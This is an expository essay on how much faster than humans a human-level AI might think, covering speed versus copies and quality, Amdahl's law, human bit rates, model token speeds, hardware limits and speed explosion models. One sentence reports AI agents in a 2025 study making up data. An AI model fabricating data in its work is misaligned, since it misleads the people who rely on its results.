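# Thinking speed after human-level AI: what several times human processing power would make achievable

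## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as a capable human professional. Much of the literature on what would follow deals with minds that think better than any human. A simpler possibility is that the machine gets faster but no smarter, as its owners move it to better computers and a year of human-quality thinking takes a month, then a week. Writers on AI have discussed how much this speedup alone would change since at least the 1990s. One answer is that the years when machines think faster than humans, but no better, could matter more than whatever comes after.

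The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set out the core of the idea in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He supposed that all software development stops once AI reaches human level, and that the machines learn no new skills by themselves. At the time, processor speed was doubling about every eighteen months, so the same program would think twice as fast on hardware built eighteen months later. A few more doublings would produce an intellect with roughly the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed. At that pace, three doublings would take four and a half years and make it eight times as fast as the original.

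Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence", adopted from earlier usage, for a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Most later writers call this "speed superintelligence". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used "weak superhumanity" to mean fast thinking. He contrasted it with a "strong" kind that would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, and he thought the strong kind was the one that mattered. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever produce a human insight.

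### The argument step by step

Written out, the reasoning has four premises.

1. At some date a human-level AI exists.
2. After that date, the computing power available for running it goes on growing.
3. With more computing power, the same AI does the same thinking in less time and no worse.
4. For some problems that people care about, thinking is the scarce ingredient, so more human-quality thinking per year brings more solutions per year.

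Bostrom's passage contains the first three and stops at the fast mind. He wanted to show that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, and he added two further reasons for expecting this: money would pour into the field once machines reached human level, and one machine could copy skills from another without repeating the training. The premise about scarce thinking needs a defence of its own. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, offer one from ordinary laboratory life, where companies complain that research staff are expensive and hard to find and do not complain that nature is too slow. (They expect clever experimenters to find ways round most slow experiments.)

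The inference from more computing power to faster thinking is weaker than it looked in 1998. In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its enormous power from many processors working in parallel, with no dramatic gain in the speed of each. He therefore advised readers to track how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys rather than processor speed. That measure is sensible for estimating when human-level AI might arrive, but it leaves a gap in the argument about speed, because a thousand ordinary processors do not automatically make one mind think a thousand times faster.

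Two different conclusions hang on these premises, and a person can accept either without the other.

One of the argument's claims concerns the interval, meaning the period from the first human-level AI to machines with many times human processing power. If thinking speeds up early in the interval, a great deal of research, planning and invention could happen during it, before any machine is cleverer than the best people. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes the related complaint that people tend to discuss the final stage, when AIs are to humans as humans are to mice, and neglect the period when AIs are only beginning to outdo people at open-ended tasks such as AI research. But the interval can be the important period only if it lasts long enough for all this thinking. Fast machines might end it early by designing better minds or by designing ever faster computers, which writers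 call a speed explosion.

The other conclusion is that a faster mind can do more than deliver the same things sooner. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives reasons for this in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He points out that if everything sped up equally nobody would notice any change, so "speeding up" always means that some events gain on others. Part of the value of speed is more output per hour, or hours freed for something else. But a gain in speed can also put one event ahead of another that used to come first. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shock wave reaches them, and a system with detectors too slow for that would be useless. Sandberg describes a similar threshold for self-driving cars, which became possible in natural environments around 2006, when computers could make driving decisions within the seconds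 that driving allows. Some results also have no value until they can be obtained soon enough, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that would have taken years to compute.

These examples are good evidence that thresholds exist. Most of them come from control systems with deadlines of seconds or less, so they don't by themselves show that research has similar deadlines. But some research does, since a vaccine has to be ready before the epidemic passes, and a line of thought has to be short enough for someone to finish in a lifetime.

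Vinge made a much larger claim for speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, whereas people can run "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running those simulations at much higher speed would leave the human past as far behind as humans left the lower animals. This comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because imagining outcomes gave humans a new ability as well as a faster way of doing an old job. Judging by Vinge's own remark about the dog, the new ability may account for most of the difference.

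### Speed, copies or better thinking

Suppose a laboratory has ten times the computing power that one human-level AI needs. It could run that AI ten times as fast, run ten copies at human speed, or keep one AI at human speed and use the extra power to make each thought better, for instance by letting it consider more possibilities before answering. "Processing power" covers all of these, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

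Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives each its own name. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and does best on work that its members can split up and do at the same time. More members improve it, and so does better organisation.
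- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

The summary compares them to a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

*Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, defines the term so that the system as a whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Ten copies of a competent engineer would not meet this standard. Bostrom's 1998 definition was stricter and excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

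Making one person ten times faster gives different results from using ten people, even on small jobs. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The summary also reports Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The three kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks at first (direct reach), but each could eventually build the others, so all three can ultimately accomplish the same things (indirect reach). This bears on the interval because, if a merely fast mind can use its extra time to create a cleverer one, even a reader who shares Vinge's low opinion of speed has a reason to care about speed.

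Owners may not be able to choose freely among the three uses of computing power. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguishes serial power, which makes each step of a computation finish sooner, from parallel power, which lets more steps run at once. Recent growth had been mostly in parallel power, and Sotala warned that increasing it by several orders of magnitude might produce a much smaller gain in speed. He thought the surplus might instead act like a larger working memory, allowing more simultaneous trains of thought and more considerations in each decision. His evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. This evidence is indirect, because larger brains differ from smaller ones in more than processor count, but it gives the third use some support.

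### Speed-up factors and subjective time

A machine's speed-up factor is the number of hours a person would need to do one hour of the machine's thinking at equal quality. Only finished work counts, so a program that writes a hundred times as fast as a programmer but needs ten attempts to produce what the programmer gets right the first time has a factor of ten.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses the same convention in defining a "superhuman coder". A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would complete coding tasks thirty times as fast. The forecast specifies that this speed refers to how long the tasks take, and need not match the rate at which the agent writes or "thinks". The definition also separates speed from the number of copies.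 Together they give 900 times the coding labour of the human staff, but work that a single agent must do from start to finish is completed only thirty times as fast.

Calendar time is time by the clock on the wall. Subjective time is the amount of human-equivalent thinking that a machine gets done in it, and the word implies nothing about whether the machine experiences anything. Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up factor:

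| Speed-up factor | One day holds | One month holds | One year holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 5 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3.3 months | 8.3 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 83 years | 1,000 years |

These figures assume thinking around the clock. A professional works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,766 hours in a year, so multiplying the entries by about 4.4 converts them to working years. A day at a factor of 1,000 is then equivalent to about twelve years of full-time work. Sotala observes that even a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

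Bostrom's 2014 book considers speeds far beyond those in the table. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since a book that normally takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds at the lower speed, and eight hours at the higher speed is equivalent to a little over 900 years. In the same passage, a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed watches a friend's dropped teacup fall to the carpet over several hours. That is too long, because a one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to that mind.

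Loosemore and Goertzel write that in a world at 1,000 times the human level, AI scientists could go from high-school physics to the invention of relativity in a single day, if the whole increase were in speed of thought. Albert Einstein entered the Zurich polytechnic in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905. A day at 1,000 times human speed contains 2.7 subjective years, or about twelve working years. Working years are the fairer comparison with Einstein's nine, because he slept and had a job at the patent office for the last three. By that measure, special relativity would take less than a day. General relativity followed in 1915, nineteen years after Einstein left school, and nineteen working years would take about a day and a half.

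So the arithmetic in the example holds, but the example also assumes that the machine already has Einstein's ability. Most physicists given twelve more years would not have found relativity. The factor of 1,000 only determines how soon the machine finishes.

### Why 100 to 1,000

Loosemore and Goertzel use 1H to mean human-level general intelligence, and they limit their argument to the rise from 1H to 100H or 1,000H. They follow the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. As they read him, Good claimed that a human-level machine would soon become far more intelligent than a human, but not that it would keep improving without limit.

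Even the lower end of the range would bring a different kind of future. If machines made discoveries at 100 or 1,000 times the present human rate, the result would be unlike any future in which people did the inventing, however much people improved themselves. No human, not even a future Einstein, will go from a child's knowledge of science to relativity in a day. The two authors are therefore not very concerned with how long it takes to reach such rates. Even if it took a century, the world would be very different for the rest of history. They make no argument about increases above 1,000 times, because they think million-fold or trillion-fold increases are beyond what anyone can sensibly analyse at this stage.

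They also think hardware alone could cover the range. Making a mind think more deeply may run into limits nobody yet understands, whereas engineers have been making computers faster for decades. A brain-like machine whose parts signalled at the speed of neurons would exchange information about once a millisecond. Electronics could do this much faster, and they call a thousand-fold gain from the change of material a conservative estimate. If improving the software proved too hard, the AI could work on faster hardware instead.

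Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range. This weakens the H scale, because 1,000H has a clear meaning for speed but none for depth of thought, so the numbers in their argument measure only speed. In one year, a single 1,000H mind would do a thousand years of one person's nonstop thinking. That is about 4,400 working years, which a research organisation with 4,400 staff already does every year. Bringing the next thousand years of science in one year, as they suggest a 1,000H machine might, would take a large population of such minds. They do expect one, since they regard the copying of expert AIs as one of the main causes of the intelligence explosion.

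### Serial work, parallel work and Amdahl's law

The advantage of a mind running at 1,000 times human speed over 4,400 people depends on how the steps of a task depend on one another. Work is parallel when people or processors can do the steps at the same time, and serial when each step has to wait for the one before. Sandberg's example of parallel work is adding up a list of numbers. One processor adding 1,024 numbers performs 1,023 additions in a row. Enough processors can add all the pairs of numbers at once, then all the pairs of sums, and reach the total after ten rounds. Tracing the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity is serial, because each position depends on the previous ones. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the critical path, and a faster processor can complete it sooner, but extra processors cannot.

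The computer architect Gene Amdahl saw early what this implies for machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) reported that the housekeeping involved in managing data took up 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that it appeared to be sequential. Special-purpose designs might halve that share, though he doubted they could cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors its builders added. His paper has no equations, but later writers turned the reasoning into a formula that now bears his name. If a share *p* of a task runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole task speeds up by

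1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The formula also applies to a project that mixes thinking with waiting. A ten-month project might involve nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for a delivery. If a machine does the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes 0.9 months and the project takes 1.9, making it about 5.3 times faster overall. If the machine thinks 1,000 times faster, the thinking takes less than seven hours, but the project is still only 9.9 times faster. However fast the machine thinks, the month of waiting keeps the overall speed-up below ten.

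Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size, whereas people who get a more powerful computer use it on larger problems, choosing a finer grid or more time steps. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics problems on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and compared its running time with the time a single processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem.

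By the same reasoning, the ten-month project could keep its deadline and its one month of waiting, with the other nine months spent thinking at ten times human speed. It would then contain ninety months of thought and would have taken an unaided person 91 months, so the gain is a factor of 9.1, where Amdahl's formula gave 5.3. At 1,000 times human speed, the gain is about 900. These figures illustrate the argument's second conclusion, that a much bigger problem can be solved by the old deadline. They assume that the waiting stays at one month as the amount of thinking grows. In Gustafson's programs, the serial parts, such as loading the program and moving data in and out, did stay roughly constant as the problems grew, but a research project with ten times as much thought may well need more deliveries.

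## How fast machines think now compared with people

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. Many estimates of how fast AI could think start from this difference, including one in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second, while a fast neuron, by their figures, fires a hundred times a second. They conclude that an AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human.

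Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. The thousand operations cover only passing on a spike. A neuron also has to combine its inputs to determine whether it fires, and nobody knows how many steps a machine would need for that. They would be surprised if it took well over a thousand sequential steps.

Even if they are right about the neuron, we can't work out the speed of a thought from the speed of a component without knowing how many steps the thought takes. Today's language models take a great many. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, writes 62.2 tokens a second, according to the page *Claude Fable 5.1* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. (A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word.) Each token takes 16 milliseconds, long enough for a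 transistor to switch 16 million times. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces a token every 0.3 seconds, long enough for a fast neuron to fire thirty times. The transistor is ten million times as fast as the neuron, but the machine uses about half a million times as many component steps per token, so it produces tokens only 19 times as fast as the speaker.

### How fast people think

Researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers and found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, as reported in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*. A small fraction of the volunteers reached 120. Most people talk faster than they type, and guidelines for narrating English presentations recommend 160 words a minute.

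The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give evidence that these speeds reflect slow minds at least as much as slow fingers and tongues. They estimate how many bits of information people process per second in different activities, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist writes two words a second, or ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability, since even experts slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. By the same calculation, narration at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits a second.

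Zheng and Meister then looked for tasks that hand speed could not limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds managed 17.7. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister concludes from such cases that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

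Ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The speech figure is three times their figure for English narration, which suggests that the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers count the information in a word.

Critics accept the estimate for deliberate tasks but dispute how far it extends. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he expects much higher rates for unconscious processes such as walking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a published comment in which he and Pruszynski add that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the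 neurons in the central nervous system. This is a serious objection to Zheng and Meister's claim about human behaviour as a whole, but it matters less for comparing research or planning, which are mostly deliberate. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the brain's upper limit is "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

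Using the number to compare minds has a bigger problem. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of about thirty legal moves has removed about five bits of uncertainty. By this measure the player is over a thousand times slower than a typist, but nobody would conclude that the typist is thinking harder. Bits also add nothing to a comparison between a person and a model that both write English, because each word carries the same information whoever writes it, so the ratio of bits equals the ratio of words. Zheng and Meister do, however, give a reason to treat the pace of speech as a fair stand-in for the pace of deliberate thought in words.

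### How fast models write

A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words, or about 3.3 tokens, a second. Dividing a model's output rate in tokens per second by 3.3 gives how many times faster than speech it writes.

The strongest models are not the fastest. Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's leading models of 2026, writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A fast mode runs at roughly 2.5 times that speed. In mid-2026 the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Inception Labs' Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, more than twice as fast as the runner-up. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, whereas most language models write one token at a time.

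A model of the usual kind had come close to that speed by November. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a test of a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. A single session ran at 848 tokens per second, compared with 596 for a single session on the same rack a month earlier. A separate test with a compiler from Together AI reached 1,205 tokens per second.

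| Model | Tokens per second | Compared with speech (150 words a minute) | Compared with average typing (51 words a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 16 times | 47 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 19 times | 55 times |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 40 times | 116 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one session | 848 | 254 times | 748 times |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 282 times | 829 times |
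| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Together AI compiler | 1,205 | 362 times | 1,063 times |

Models read much faster than they write because all of the text is available from the start and they can process many tokens at once. In one test from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as independent of hardware vendors, a model receives about 8,000 tokens, equivalent to 6,000 words, and then begins to answer. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a result in which DeepSeek V4 Pro produced its first token after 0.35 seconds. A person would need 11 to 18 minutes to read the same amount at Zheng and Meister's reading rates, which come to between 340 and 540 words a minute by the typist's conversion. The model is therefore about 2,000 to 3,000 times as fast as the person, a far larger advantage than it has in writing.

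### From tokens to finished work

A speed-up factor compares how long a person and a model take to finish work of equal quality, so none of the figures in the table is one. A small, fast model has no speed-up factor for a problem it cannot solve. Even if it can solve the problem, it may need more words than a person and several attempts, and it may have to wait while other programs run.

Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug and thinks in words at the pace of speech the whole time, producing 12,000 tokens of thought. A model writing 848 tokens a second could produce as much text in 14 seconds, 254 times as fast. If the model needs five times as many tokens, because it writes out steps that the programmer skips and follows more dead ends, it takes 71 seconds. If the first attempt fails and the model starts again, it takes 142 seconds. If each attempt also includes fifty one-second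 pauses while the model searches files or runs tests, the total is 242 seconds, and the model is 15 times as fast as the programmer. On the same assumptions, a model writing 62.2 tokens a second would take 34 minutes, which is less than twice as fast as the programmer.

The numbers of tokens and attempts in this example are invented, but the pauses are realistic. An agent's job takes 20 to 100 turns, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. The recorded coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* contain delays of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second. In the example, the pauses take up 5% of the slower model's time and 41% of the faster model's. By Amdahl's reasoning, a model that wrote instantly would still spend 100 seconds on pauses, so it would be only 36 times as fast as the programmer.

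Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 110 million tokens to complete the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index of model ability. That is about 82 million words, more than a person could speak in a year without stopping. A single instance would need about twenty days to write that much at the measured speed.

Converting from tokens can also understate how much faster models are than people. People at work rarely think in a steady stream of words. They get tired, lose focus and answer messages, and a specialist may spend a day on a three-page memo that a model can write in a minute. Timing a person and a model on the same task would settle the comparison for that task.

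OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, which the professionals wrote and also completed. The best models of that year were roughly 100 times as fast as the professionals. That figure counts only the model's computing time and leaves out the time people would need to check the result, ask for changes and fit it into their work. Judges also preferred the professionals' work in somewhat more than half of the comparisons, even against the best model. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents working through the same tasks. The agents took 88% less time, making them about eight times as fast, but they did poorer work and sometimes made up data. At equal quality, the speed-up was therefore lower than either study's raw ratio.

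RE-Bench (2024), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning research problems. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress and then stopped improving, while the experts kept learning from what they had tried. No single speed-up factor therefore describes the 2024 agents on these problems, and it isn't clear that more speed of the same kind would have helped them over 32 hours.

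All three comparisons used models that are now well out of date. Newer models fail less often and stay productive for longer, so they lose less of their raw speed to retries. The size of this improvement will vary by type of work and can't be calculated from the ratio of tokens to speech.

### What limits the speed of one model

Adding chips speeds up a single language model less than proportionally because of how it produces text. *Inference economics of language models* (Ege Erdil, 2025) analyzes the reasons using a mathematical model that reproduces the speeds of commercial services fairly well.

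The first constraint on speed is that each token depends on the tokens before it. A typical model passes its input through a stack of layers, chooses a token, adds it to the text and passes the result through the layers again. It must finish each token before starting the next, so the time for one pass through the layers determines how fast it writes.

During each pass, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The weights are the numbers that the model acquired in training. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion of them, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory. If a single H100 could hold all the weights, reading them once would take 42 milliseconds, and the model could write no more than 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token would take only 0.14 milliseconds. The chip would spend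 more than 99% of its time waiting for data, so doing the arithmetic ten times faster would hardly help.

Splitting the weights among several chips lets each one read a smaller share. But then no chip has the whole result, and the chips have to combine their partial results before they can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its chips must stop and exchange data 320 times for every token. Each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, with *N* chips and a microsecond for each hop between neighbours, the time per token for this model is

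320 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + 42 milliseconds / *N*

The first part is the time spent exchanging data and grows with the number of chips. The second is the time spent reading memory and shrinks. Putting in some numbers gives:

| Chips | Reading memory (ms) | Exchanging data (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

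With more than 26 chips, the model slows down. Someone with a hundred chips would get a faster model by running it on about a quarter of them and leaving the rest idle or using them to run other copies. Better wiring between large numbers of chips would reduce the slowdown, but each exchange between chips would still add some delay. So total computing power can keep growing without making any single copy faster.

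Nvidia's chips provide similar evidence. Erdil calculates that a compressed version of Llama 3 70B could produce at most 105 tokens a second on the V100, introduced in 2017, and 152 on the H100, introduced in 2022. The H100 does about eight times as much arithmetic per second, equivalent to Bostrom's three doublings, but its calculated top speed for this model is only 45% higher.

Larger models are slower. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights writes half as fast. This applies to models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models divide most of their weights among "experts" and use only a few experts at a time, so fewer weights have to be read. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion weights for each token, which helps explain how a model of its size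 can write so fast.

#### Sharing a machine with other users

Once a chip has fetched the weights for one user's token, it can use them for other users' tokens in almost no extra time, because it has arithmetic capacity to spare. Companies therefore process many requests in a batch. In the simplest case, with one H100 and short texts, the numbers above imply that a batch can hold about 300 requests before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights and the requests begin to delay one another. In practice the slowdown comes earlier, because chips have to exchange more data with each added request.

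In InferenceX tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 216 tokens a second when answering a single request, and about 40 a second for each request when answering 64 at once. The second test ran on an older chip, which accounts for some of the difference, but the total output was still about 2,560 tokens a second, twelve times as much as for the single request. Companies accept the slowdown because processing requests together costs less. In an experiment described in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost of running a medical language model by a factor of 2.6.

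The speeds that customers see are therefore partly a commercial choice. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the research group Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, about ten times the pace of speech. Someone reading the answers has little use for more speed, but an agent working alone for hours could benefit from much more. Anthropic's fast mode suggests that the strongest models can run at more than twice their usual speed for customers who want it.

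#### Long tasks

To write each new token, a model also has to read its whole key-value cache, a stored record of the tokens it has already read and written. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes and whose cache takes up 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. The hardware can read the weights once for many users, but it has to read a separate cache for each user because their texts differ. With more than seven users at that length, the caches take up more memory than the weights.

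This affects long tasks, which matter most to the argument about fast minds. The coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* grow beyond 100,000 tokens, and a research project lasting subjective months would produce far more text. Newer designs store less data per token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, needs about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2.

#### Ways around the limits

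Speculative decoding, a widely used method, partly avoids the need to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. The method uses the two models' probabilities to ensure that the final text has the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone, so it increases speed without reducing quality. If the large model accepts each guess with 80% probability and the small one guesses five tokens at a time, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. The small model also takes time to run, and Erdil estimates a net speed gain of 66% for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for a model with 405 billion weights.

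Storing each weight with fewer digits reduces the data to be read. Halving the precision shortens the time per token by around 20% and sometimes slightly reduces accuracy.

Specialised chips can reduce the memory problem. Groq's chips keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory and can read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. But in 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best service using Nvidia chips. Each Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so even the compressed version of Llama 3 70B would need about 300 of them, and the data would still have to travel between chips.

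Despite these obstacles, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the computing power of the chips themselves grew 2.6-fold. This capacity is the combined output of all the agents those chips could run, so it can grow without any single agent thinking faster.

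## How long it takes to get from human speed to many times human speed

The time it takes to get from human speed to many times human speed depends on how quickly a human-level AI gets faster, and on whether its own work helps speed it up. A simple starting point is to assume that the first human-level AI thinks at exactly human speed and that its hardware improves at the rate Bostrom gave for processors in 1998, doubling every eighteen months.

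### Steady doubling

If people keep improving computers at the usual pace, the AI's speed doubles every 1.5 years, so after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/1.5) times human speed. Reaching ten times human speed takes 3.3 doublings, or about five years. Reaching 100 times takes about ten years, and 1,000 times takes about fifteen.

Since each factor of ten takes five years, the starting speed matters a lot. Today's models already write much faster than people speak. If the first human-level AI worked at ten times human speed, the interval would be five years shorter. It could also start slower than people. Models often give better answers when they use more computation on each problem (test-time compute), and the first system might reach human quality only by working through every question at great length. An AI that started at a tenth of human speed would need five years to catch up with people.

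### The speed explosion

In the steady case, AIs contribute nothing to the hardware, but human-level AIs could design computers, since that is intellectual work. If they also run on the chips they design, each improvement speeds up the designers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion". He quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

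If each doubling takes *T* subjective years, the calendar time for *n* doublings is

*T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + … + *T*/2^(*n*−1) = 2*T*(1 − 2^(−*n*))

The total time stays below 2*T*, however many doublings there are. If *T* is eighteen months, the limit is three years. The AIs reach ten times human speed after 2.7 years, 100 times after 2.97 years, and 1,000 times ten days later. All later doublings happen in the last 26 hours of the third year.

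Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he wrote it as a differential equation. Computer speed grows exponentially with *y*, the subjective time that researchers have spent on it, and subjective time passes at a rate equal to computer speed. In suitable units,

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

This goes to infinity at date *C*, which is 2.2 years after the start for an eighteen-month doubling time. That is earlier than the sum's three years because in the equation the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, whereas in the sum they have to wait for each full doubling.

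Yudkowsky distinguished this from using better computers as tools. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had used ten-year-old computers, a doubling would have taken them nineteen months instead of eighteen, and that computers from ten years in the future would have cut it to seventeen. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of them. But if the engineers ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make all their work 64 times as fast. A technical problem that held up chip progress for ten subjective years would last about eight weeks at that speed.

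Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". To make the equation work, he had to suppose that the whole economy, including the factories' investors and customers, ran on the chips, and that robots gave the researchers equally fast hands and eyes. He offered the scenario to illustrate how strongly feedback can change a growth curve.

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the feedback in Solomonoff's paper comes from the number of researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Computing power per dollar is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the amount spent on new machines each year. Then

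d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

With more researchers, the price of computing falls faster, and as it falls, the same budget buys more machine researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, which means a research community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and *c* reaches infinity in about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes eleven years, and at a hundredth it takes twenty-one and a half, less than five times as long as at *R* = 1.

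Solomonoff expected his equations to break down near the point where they reach infinity. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was likely within the eleven years. But none of his machines has to think faster than a person. His equations assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which is a stronger assumption than Yudkowsky's, because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

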